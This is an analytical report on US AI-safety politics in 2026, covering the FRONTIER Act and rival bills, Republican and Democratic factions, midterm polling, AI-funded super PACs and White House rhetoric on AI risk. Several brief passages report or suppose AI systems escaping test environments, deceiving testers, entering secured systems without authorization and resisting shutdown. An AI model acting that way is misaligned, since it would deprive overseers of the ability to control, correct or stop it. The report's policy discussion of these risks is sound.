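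The bill gives an outside assessor 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary after finding that such a catastrophe is imminent. The secretary may then suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The company can demand a hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order. Anthropic had none of these protections when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who gave a different reason, such as export control, might still be able to avoid the procedure.

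Under the July text, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, but they could still regulate the use of AI and protect children. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft because its pre-emption went too far, now supported the bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

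Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, was less satisfied. Its president, Brad Carson, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that state laws would lose force immediately, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. Even the simplest federal duties would take effect after pre-emption, since large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. Carson also pointed out that this pre-emption had no end date. The June draft would have taken more power from states, but only temporarily.

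Carson also objects that developers would make the first decision about releasing a dangerous model. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the company that hopes to sell the model would judge whether they do. The thresholds may also be a problem, because the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives officials the power to raise them but not to lower them. A dangerous model that was cheap to train could therefore escape the rules, a concern that was one of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047.

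In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the bill's six sponsors gave different reasons for supporting it. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that it spared start-ups. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill an imperfect first step that could pass.

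Their agreement may have been what Jacobson and her colleagues call pseudo-consensus. Trahan was apparently preparing a stronger version in November, soon after Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

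Letting states set stricter rules than federal law removes the single national standard, which was the main thing Republicans got from the deal. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The timing suggests that Trahan expects to need fewer Republican votes next year, though the new version may also be a response to the summer's incidents.

### Four other proposals

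Congress's term ends in early January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then dies, and its sponsors have to start again.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Main requirement | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill on catastrophic risk | John Thune (R), Cruz (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | Reasonable precautions against catastrophe, backed by government tests | Talks stalled in September |
| Federal evaluation programme | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Developers submit advanced models for government testing | Introduced |
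| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Developers keep the ability to shut their systems down | Lieu plans to push for it in the new Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | No release of superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development | Introduced in both chambers in September |

Thune is the Republican majority leader, so the proposal under negotiation in the Senate had the best chance of reaching the floor. It would give developers a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test a model, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, with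 a role for federal courts, and planned to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

The senators agreed more on the subject than on the remedy. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that Cruz described a bill about "biological or nuclear threats", while Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

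Carson thinks supporters of federal rules may have to compromise on how easily the government should be able to shut down a model, and on whether a bill should cover only extreme risks or also liability and children's use of chatbots. The second question probably makes agreement harder for Democrats, many of whom care at least as much about children and jobs as about biological weapons. In November Cruz still hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

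**Hawley and Blumenthal.** An Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times called Hawley and Blumenthal's bill the toughest of the bills, because developers would have to submit their models to the government for testing. Hawley and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, both want the government to do the testing, so their partnership doesn't depend on a trade like Obernolte and Trahan's. Winning more Republican support will be harder, because the bill relies on formal government regulation, the issue that most divided the state legislators in Jacobson's survey. Hawley has also joined Chris Murphy, another Connecticut Democrat, on a bill that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies responsible.

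The Lieu–Moran bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to shut down a system that had caused certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A kill switch like this is easy to explain and requires little of a company until something has gone wrong, which makes it a good basis for a coalition but a limited safety measure. A company can't switch off copies of a model that other people are running on their own computers, and the most worrying system would be one that resists being shut down.

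A bill from Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Violators could face 20 years in prison. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorization, and keep running when a person tries to turn it off.

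Some existing models already meet the first two criteria, so much depends on how many a model has to meet. Sanders has allies on the right, including Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican who has worked with him on AI legislation. But members who think China will carry on regardless, including some Democrats and most Republicans, have little reason to support an American pause.

### Republican factions

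Many Republicans want the government to stay out of AI as far as possible. Tom McClintock of California told NOTUS that AI could greatly improve life for everyone and that "the less government is involved in this, the better". House Speaker Mike Johnson was more cautious in September, saying he would call members back for a vote "if we had the solution", but he feared that Congress would rush into rules it did not understand and lose the race with China. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that he wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies to meet first.

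Other Republicans, including Thune, Cruz and Obernolte, want federal rules for the worst risks and a single national standard. Obernolte studied AI at university and founded a video game company; his position is compatible with loyalty to Trump, who has endorsed him several times (Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026)).

Hawley, Blackburn and Greene start from a distrust of large technology companies. They talk more about children, workers and the rights of states, and they resist pre-emption more than Obernolte does. Many Democrats share some of these concerns, but the shared concerns are often not about AI safety.

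Trump's "hoax" posts in September drew objections from across the Republican Party. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW they took the risks of AI seriously. John Kennedy of Louisiana worried that AI systems could become something like an independent species that no longer worked for people. Ralph Norman of South Carolina, usually close to Trump, did not think the concerns were a hoax. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota commented more on voters than on AI, calling Trump's stance "the least popular position in America".

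A dozen or so is a small share of the Republicans in Congress, and a member can agree that a danger exists without supporting a bill. Hawley and Nick Langworthy of New York went further and argued that Congress had a legitimate role in regulating AI. Johnson defended Trump, saying the president had only meant to reject predictions that everyone would be dead in ten years. Still, the episode is good evidence that Republicans don't all share Trump's view of the risk.

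### Democratic factions

Democrats agree more about the urgency of acting on AI than about what to do. In September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, but they did not have one particular bill in mind.

Sanders, Casar and Ro Khanna of California want to stop the most advanced AI work until the government can control it. Khanna co-sponsored the ban and plans his own bill to forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Employees who switched off safety features could face criminal penalties. Supporters of a halt argue that nobody should build a technology that many of its own experts say they cannot control.

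More proposals, including those from Klobuchar, Trahan and Lieu, would let development continue under supervision. Warner wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to lead a process for testing and verifying models, and Cantwell wants developers to promptly report any loss of control. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and won a House seat in November, favours independently verified safety standards, with fines for companies that break them.

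Some Democrats put more weight on good relations with the industry. Barack Obama, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi endorsed Project Blueprint, which aims to rebuild ties between Democrats and technology companies and to promote what Harris called "sensible" oversight. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist, funds the project and has also supported Leading the Future, the industry super PAC that helped weaken state AI laws. Endorsing the project doesn't imply opposing safety rules, and Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority in the same week.

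Party is evidently a poor guide to who believes warnings about AI. Some left-wing writers outside Congress distrust them. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Democrats should use existing laws, and that the AI companies may want a slowdown because they are spending money so quickly. Trump also says existing laws are enough, and his adviser David Sacks also suspects the companies' motives.

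### What a Democratic Congress can and cannot do

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027. The largest immediate change is that they will control the agenda. Hakeem Jeffries of New York, who is set to become Speaker, will decide which bills get a House vote, and Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies without Trump's signature. Democrats have already said they will examine how companies disclose safety incidents and how the administration has handled chip exports to China.

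Lawmakers have not settled who would write an AI bill. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a select committee to bring the work on AI together in one place. Some incoming chairs have lobbied against such a committee in the House to protect their own powers, and Cruz says that taking the subject away from existing Senate committees "makes no sense" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). As of early December, lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a bill or on pre-emption (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026)).

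Even if united, Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, which looks possible for a bill limited to catastrophic risk. To override a veto, they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, far more than have sponsored or cosponsored any of these safety bills.

Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, although two weeks later his accord with the companies left open the possibility of putting its checks into law. To win his support, Democrats could match their proposals to the White House's March framework, as Owen Daniels of CSET, a Georgetown research centre, suggests. But the framework also calls for pre-emption, which Trahan's rewrite moves away from.

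Members could also attach AI rules to a bill that Trump needs. Both parties are trying this with limits on chip sales to China, which Johnson and Jeffries want in the next defence bill. Republicans can support those limits as a way to beat China, an advantage that safety rules lack.

If Congress and Trump can't agree, state laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down. Democrats can accept that more easily than Trump can. A Democratic House is very unlikely to pass the pre-emption he has asked for unless it comes with strict federal rules, and six more states will have Democratic governors in 2027.

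## When AI risk becomes a campaign issue

A subject becomes a campaign issue when voters care about it, candidates take different positions on it, and voters trust one party more than the other to deal with it. Voters won't punish anyone over a subject they don't care about, and they can't use it to choose between candidates who agree. A party also gains little by raising it if voters trust the other party just as much. In the 2026 midterms, voters cared somewhat about AI and candidates in some races disagreed on it, but voters didn't trust either party much more than the other to deal with it.

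### How much AI mattered to voters

The best-known figure comes from NBC's exit poll. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report the same total, with 23% choosing "crucial" and 33% "major", but they say the question was only about data centres.

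When a question joins two subjects, the answers don't show which one people had in mind. A farmer who doesn't want a data centre next door, an electrician who hopes to wire it, a graduate who can't find a first job and someone who fears that AI will kill everyone could all answer "crucial". So 56% is an upper limit on the share of voters for whom AI safety was a major factor, and the real share could be far lower.

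Voters could call several issues crucial. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) reports that more than half said this about government corruption, and slightly fewer about the cost of living. For AI and data centres, the share was 23%, less than half that of either issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that data centres were a major factor but not the most crucial issue.

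The networks' polls probably don't confirm one another, because they seem to share the same interviews. The research firm SSRS surveyed tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets, with a margin of error of 0.6 points, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026). In the previous year's elections, SSRS worked for ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC together, according to CBS News (2025). The large sample makes the results very precise, but it doesn't fix the problem of a question that has two subjects.

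One candidate's account gives a rough idea of the range of voters' concerns about AI. In The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, a congressional candidate who had been a visiting scholar at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center describes a plan to avoid AI for the first few months of the campaign, but voters asked about it at every event in the first week. They asked how to protect children from addiction and self-harm and ageing parents from scams, and which skills were still worth teaching. A watermelon grower worried that "rogue bots" might kill everyone. At one town hall, a third of the questions were about AI, or more than half if questions about data centres are included.

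### Data centres, jobs, children and extinction

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These were the closest thing to a direct vote on AI, but Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. The measures also ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval.

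The measures were about whether and how a company could put up a building. In earlier CBS News polling, people who disliked the idea of a local data centre were worried about the environment and resources, although more people expected data centres to help local tax revenue than to hurt it. Someone who thinks the extinction warnings are nonsense could easily vote for a ban because of electricity bills. A ban doesn't require any developer to test a model, and the company may build its data centre elsewhere.

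Voters' views on data centres and AI risk are somewhat connected. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stood for voters' fears about losing their jobs, rising energy prices and the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs". That seems plausible, but none of these fears is about losing control of an AI system.

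Candidates campaigned on several of these concerns, and only some of their proposals dealt with AI safety.

| Concern | Candidate | Proposal or message | AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Gina Hinojosa (D), governor of Texas | A moratorium on construction | No |
| Jobs | James Talarico (D), senator for Texas | Action against job losses caused by AI | No |
| Children | Ken Paxton (R), senator for Texas | Limits on how AI bots interact with young users | Usually a separate subject |
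| Loss of control | Jon Ossoff (D), senator for Georgia | Inspectors in frontier laboratories and an international treaty | Yes |

Data centres were the most useful of these subjects to Democrats, who had already campaigned on them in the 2025 state elections. Weigel reports that Democrats won those elections wherever they campaigned on limits to AI, and several of them wanted companies to pay more for the electricity their data centres used. This fitted the party's wider message about the cost of living. But in August 2026 Desjardins and Anderson of PBS described opposition to data centres as something that united voters. The exit polls found that most Republicans didn't want a data centre nearby, although most of those Republicans still voted for Republican candidates.

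### The Senate race in Michigan

Michigan had an unusually clear debate about AI safety. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat and former Detroit public health official, told students in September that AI was "the big existential risk of our moment", according to WKAR's *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI* (2026). He talked about hacking by AI agents, but also about data centres and jobs. Nearly all the students raised their hands when asked whether they worried that AI would make it harder to find a well-paid job.

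Candidates in the Democratic primary had already clashed over AI. El-Sayed wanted the public to own part of the AI companies, while his rivals proposed guardrails (Gibbons, 2026, *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI*). His plan would have given Americans half the equity in frontier companies and an "AI dividend".

In October El-Sayed added a second plan, which *AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026) sets out on the campaign's website. It would freeze the training and release of the most powerful systems until there were enforceable safety rules and independent scientists had certified that it was safe to continue. A new cabinet-level agency could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown. Companies would have 24 hours to report a model that escaped its test environment or deceived its testers. El-Sayed based the plan on a bill from Sanders and Casar, but his plan went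 further because it would also permanently ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, also called for slower AI development, so that the government and its partners could "catch up", and for a "national security framework", according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). On 20 August he backed a pause on building data centres in Michigan, according to Cama's *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium* (2026).

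The two candidates disagreed mainly about how to slow AI down. El-Sayed specified who could stop a company and what would have to happen before work resumed, while Rogers specified neither in his remarks on slowing AI. The state legislators in Jacobson's survey had also disagreed about formal regulation.

El-Sayed tried to make the difference look larger. His plan accused Rogers of having dismissed concerns about AI as "fearmongering", a position Rogers had publicly moved away from. It also accused him of holding up to $2.6 million in companies that would benefit from the AI boom. Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'* gives a figure of at least $1.7 million. El-Sayed also used Trump's statements on AI against Rogers, arguing that Rogers would put Trump's wishes ahead of voters'.

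Rogers lost, but it is hard to know how much AI affected the result, partly because El-Sayed also campaigned on other issues. The menu on El-Sayed's campaign website listed three priorities: money in politics, household finances and Medicare for All.

In other states, Republicans moved towards the Democrats' position on data centres. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Hinojosa called this a pause "in name only" and beat him. In Ohio, Senator Jon Husted sponsored a bill to make data centres pay for the utilities they used, but environmental campaigners attacked his votes for tax breaks, and Sherrod Brown defeated him. By the autumn, these campaigns were less about whether to restrict data centres than about which candidate sincerely intended to do so.

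Some Republicans also disagreed with their own party's president on AI rules. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia campaigned against money from AI super PACs and won a state Senate race, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

### Which party voters trust

In September, a New York Times/Siena poll found that voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that this was the Republicans' only good result in the poll. Later that month, AP-NORC (2026) found that 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The margin of error was 2.9 points, so the Democrats' lead could easily be chance.

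Republicans may have lost their lead because of Trump's "hoax" posts. Rothschild's article appeared the day after the posts, so most of the Times/Siena interviews must have taken place before the posts. AP-NORC began its interviews ten days after them. But differences in wording between the polls could also explain the change.

Trump had poor ratings on AI. *Trump and AI* polled likely voters on his performance as president and then on his handling of AI policy.

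| Opinion of Trump, September 2026 | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of him as president | 37% | 4% | 77% | 32% |
| Approve of his handling of AI policy | 19% | 4% | 40% | 15% |
| Disapprove of his handling of AI policy | 52% | 86% | 18% | 50% |
| Not sure about his handling of AI policy | 29% | 10% | 42% | 36% |

About half as many Republicans approved of his AI policy as approved of him as president, mostly because 42% weren't sure about the policy. Only 18% disapproved. Many apparently had no settled opinion of it, even though they were interviewed within two days of the posts.

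Low approval of Trump didn't automatically make people trust Democrats. A voter could dislike his policy and expect nothing better from the other party, which would explain why the largest group in AP-NORC's poll trusted neither. "Handling" AI is also vague, because someone who wants the industry to grow and someone who wants to restrain it would look for different things in a party.

According to Petrocik's theory of issue ownership, Democrats had little reason to make AI a main subject in September, because voters didn't trust them much more than Republicans on it. They may have hoped to earn that trust by taking the warnings seriously while Trump dismissed them. They could also connect AI to the economy, where they had a modest lead in the exit polls. That connection was easier to make by campaigning on data centres and electricity bills than on extinction.

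### The committees and their money

AI companies and their investors paid for much of the campaigning about AI, on both sides of the regulation debate. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules that override state laws, followed the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes the method as collecting a very large sum, using it to punish candidates who favour regulation, and supporting friendly candidates in both parties.

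The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to the group Leading the Future, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. NOTUS (2026) reports that the group and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Leading the Future supported Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through the super PAC American Mission. An associated nonprofit, Build American AI, could run advertisements about AI policy without naming its donors.

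Public First, which wants stricter rules, had a similar structure, with a nonprofit and separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans. It had one for each party because it wanted both to take up AI safety. The nonprofit, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Brad Carson, the critic of the FRONTIER Act, is one of Public First's founders.

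Two smaller groups were more hostile to the industry. Guardrails Alliance took money from teachers' unions and AI workers and wanted to make AI companies' donations "politically toxic". Tomorrow Together, which a former Harris campaign official helps lead, also opposed candidates it considered too close to the industry. Gage calls these groups populists because they worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself.

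| Group | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it supported won, with two races still undecided |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it supported won |
| Guardrails Alliance | More than $1 million against each of two candidates | All five candidates it opposed in the general election lost |
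| Tomorrow Together | Part of the safety side's $44.4 million in federal filings | All six candidates it opposed lost |

The two largest totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Gage gives much lower totals from federal filings up to 6 November, with $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for all the groups that wanted more safety or tougher rules. Her figures cover only independent expenditures, which are money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. The larger figures probably also include general advertising, gifts to other committees and running costs.

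AI groups were not the biggest spenders. NDTV Profit reports that Fairshake spent $166 million and Elon Musk more than $445 million. Andreessen and Horowitz also gave far more to politics than they gave Leading the Future. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the two men's total at $116 million, most of it for Republicans.

Leading the Future's 41 wins mostly reflect its careful choice of candidates, many of whom were running in safe seats and had little record on AI. CNBC reported earlier in the year that 25 of its 28 candidates had won their primaries and two had yet to face theirs. According to an Intercept analysis summarised by HR NEWS, the two largest networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. Spending on a primary in a safe seat makes sense because the winner usually goes to Congress.

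Candidates who won with Leading the Future's support did not always side with its donors. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received some of its largest support, wanted federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids".

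### Alex Bores's primary

The two networks spent most heavily against each other in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where one candidate was Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act on frontier models. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025, when he was well behind the front-runners. Weigel thought the attack helped him at first. Think Big spent over $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the primary in June 2026.

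Leading the Future's money may not be why Bores lost. One critic told Axios that the group did not celebrate his defeat because it knew it wasn't responsible. The critic was guessing at the group's motive, but Bores did have almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him. Fortune (2026) quotes an observer who thought it was too early to judge either side's strategy. The race also can't show how AI affects a contest between the parties, because all the candidates were Democrats.

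The victory also cost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly after the race that Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again. Bores started an advocacy group to influence the Democrats' response to AI.

### Did AI safety win the midterms?

Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Bores told Miller and colleagues that siding with the worst of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". To conclude from the results that AI safety won the midterms, all of these premises would have to be true:

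1. **AI affected how many people voted.** This is likely, since 23% called AI and data centres crucial, though some of those people would have voted the same way without the issue.
2. **Those people wanted protection from misuse, accidents or loss of control.** The evidence is weak. The exit poll didn't separate these dangers from data centres, and the ballot measures were only about data centres.
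3. **Voters could tell which candidates offered that protection.** They probably could in a few races, such as Ossoff's in Georgia. In Michigan both candidates wanted to slow AI down, and in Texas Paxton hadn't taken a position on the dangers from the large AI companies.
4. **The issue made some candidates win who would otherwise have lost.** This is the hardest premise to support, because almost any Democrat in a close race had a good chance in 2026.

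Trump's approval rating in the September AP-NORC poll was 31%, and 26% approved of his handling of the economy. Boak and colleagues report that about two thirds of voters said in November that his policies had made the economy worse, and that roughly eight in ten of them voted for a Democrat for the House. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, many more than the AI groups contested.

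The candidates Gage singles out for the two big networks allow a simple check.

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Won: Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener | Won: Ricketts. Lost: De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer |
| Leading the Future | Won: Moskowitz | Lost: Graham, Flint, Buckhout |

Candidates' party predicted the results better than which group backed them. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of the 13 candidates in the table, while predicting that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose would have been right for only eight. The comparison is rough because the table leaves out Leading the Future's many safe seats and includes Wiener's San Francisco seat, which a Republican was never likely to win. But if support for AI safety had been decisive, Public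 First's Republicans should have done better.

The populist groups' record looks more impressive, but it could have happened without their spending. Gage counts 11 defeats among 11 targets, but Husted was on both lists, so only ten people lost, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine had a 90% chance of losing anyway, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 39% of the time. A national swing against Republicans makes nine losses more likely, because it affects all the races at once. Gage also warns that the effects of the money and the swing are hard to separate.

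The tenth person, Jimmy Gomez, is a Democrat from Los Angeles, so anger at Trump doesn't easily explain why he lost. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. This is perhaps the best evidence that opposition to AI money led to someone losing a seat, but it is only one race, and a challenger can beat an incumbent for many reasons.

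South Carolina is harder to interpret. Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024, yet the Republican senator Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future and a related group had supported Graham with $3.2 million by Gage's count of federal filings, or $4.8 million by press reports. The nickname may well have worked, but inflation and corruption were also hurting Republicans. A campaign about data centres can remind voters of both, since it involves power bills and rich companies seeking favours, so AI may have helped Democrats by making those complaints more concrete.

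A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned on AI safety with Democrats in similar districts who didn't. If both groups did equally well, the issue probably had little effect on the results, though it could still change how the winners behave. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now be much more afraid of disagreeing with voters about AI than of the industry's money.

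## What the White House says about AI risk, argument by argument

Trump and his officials have made different claims about AI risk, though people often call all of their statements dismissive. Sometimes they deny the risk, sometimes they accept some risk but reject a remedy, such as a licensing agency, and sometimes they question the motives of the people who give warnings. These positions don't depend on each other. A person may fear that AI could kill everyone and still oppose a licensing agency, or distrust Anthropic and still want Congress to regulate it.

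### Who said what

| Speaker | Date | Statement | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD Vance, vice president | 11 February 2025 | The AI future won't "be won by hand-wringing about safety" | Rejects a remedy and questions motives |
| Michael Kratsios, White House science and technology director | February 2026 | International forums "maintain a general atmosphere of fear" | Mainly rejects a remedy |
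| David Sacks, presidential adviser | By May 2026 | There is a "doomer industrial complex" | Questions motives |
| Donald Trump, president | 14 September 2026 | AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" | Denies the risk and questions motives |
| Vance | 14 September 2026 | Companies' requests for regulation feel like "a bit of a trojan horse" | Questions motives |
| Defense Department technology office | Mid-September 2026 | "Americanism, not effective altruism" | Questions motives |

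Of these speakers, only Trump plainly denied that AI could take over. Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, according to the transcript in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry and that large companies might want safety rules for their own benefit. The only danger he flatly denied was that AI would replace human workers, which is usually a separate subject from AI safety. Near the end, he acknowledged that safety concerns matter, according to All Global News' *JD Vance on AI*.

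Sacks, a technology investor, was Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026, when he became co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology. On a podcast in May 2025, he called mass unemployment and a superintelligence beyond human control "legitimate things to worry about", but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account, describes his "biggest worry" as a company training a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He blames this risk of losing control of AI on the way Anthropic trains its models.

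Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quoted his phrase "doomer industrial complex" in May 2026. He used it again in September for groups that want tougher regulation and have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes how some of the movement's members moved from causes such as malaria to AI safety.

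The Defense Department's graphic attacked the same movement. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) shows that it came from the X account of the department's technology chief. The slogan implies that people who worry about the danger of AI have the wrong loyalties, but it makes no claim about how dangerous AI is. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

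Kratsios is harder to classify. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he objected to policies that focus on "speculative risks", which suggests he doubts some of the dangers. But he also said that people would not trust AI without policies to protect the public, and he favoured separate rules for particular uses and industries. His main objection was to governing AI internationally.

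Vance's "trojan horse" remark, which Rupar (2026) quotes, was also milder than Trump's posts of the same day. Vance accepted that AI has risks and wanted "smart" rules that Congress and the White House could agree on, according to Mint's *JD Vance Warns AI Regulation Push Could Be A ‘Trojan Horse’*.

### Earlier predictions of disaster

Trump's posts came within a week of a public warning by Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. In one of three posts that RedState (2026) reprints, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "no different from" the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. In another, he wrote that the people now warning about AI had recently said that climate change would end the world. In a further post, he blamed the "AI Hoax" on Democrats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s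 winning*.

As an argument, this is roughly:

1. People have often predicted that something would destroy the world.
2. Their predictions were wrong.
3. The warnings about AI are similar, and come from the same sort of people.
4. So the warnings about AI are probably wrong too.

Most earlier predictions of disaster failed, so someone who knows nothing about AI should probably start by expecting a new one to fail too. A RedState writer defends Trump this way, arguing that things almost never turn out as badly as the most strident opponents claim.

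The comparison with AI is the weak part of the argument. The Russia investigation and the impeachments were about things Trump had allegedly done, so they aren't examples of failed forecasts. Climate change involved forecasts, but even RedState's writer concedes that humans affect the climate. The warnings that prompted Trump's posts also came largely from people who build AI, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

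The track record is also less informative about extinction than about smaller disasters. If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to count it. Survivors would therefore see only failed extinction predictions, whether the past dangers had been tiny or quite large.

Smaller disasters are a fairer test, and the record on AI is more mixed for those. In May 2025 Sacks cited Anthropic's warnings that AI could help people make biological weapons as one example of sensationalism. In September 2026, as Wimbish and Dayen mention, Anthropic said it had stopped several efforts by scientists whose research could have produced such weapons. This is the kind of event Anthropic had predicted, though anyone who distrusts the company will discount its account.

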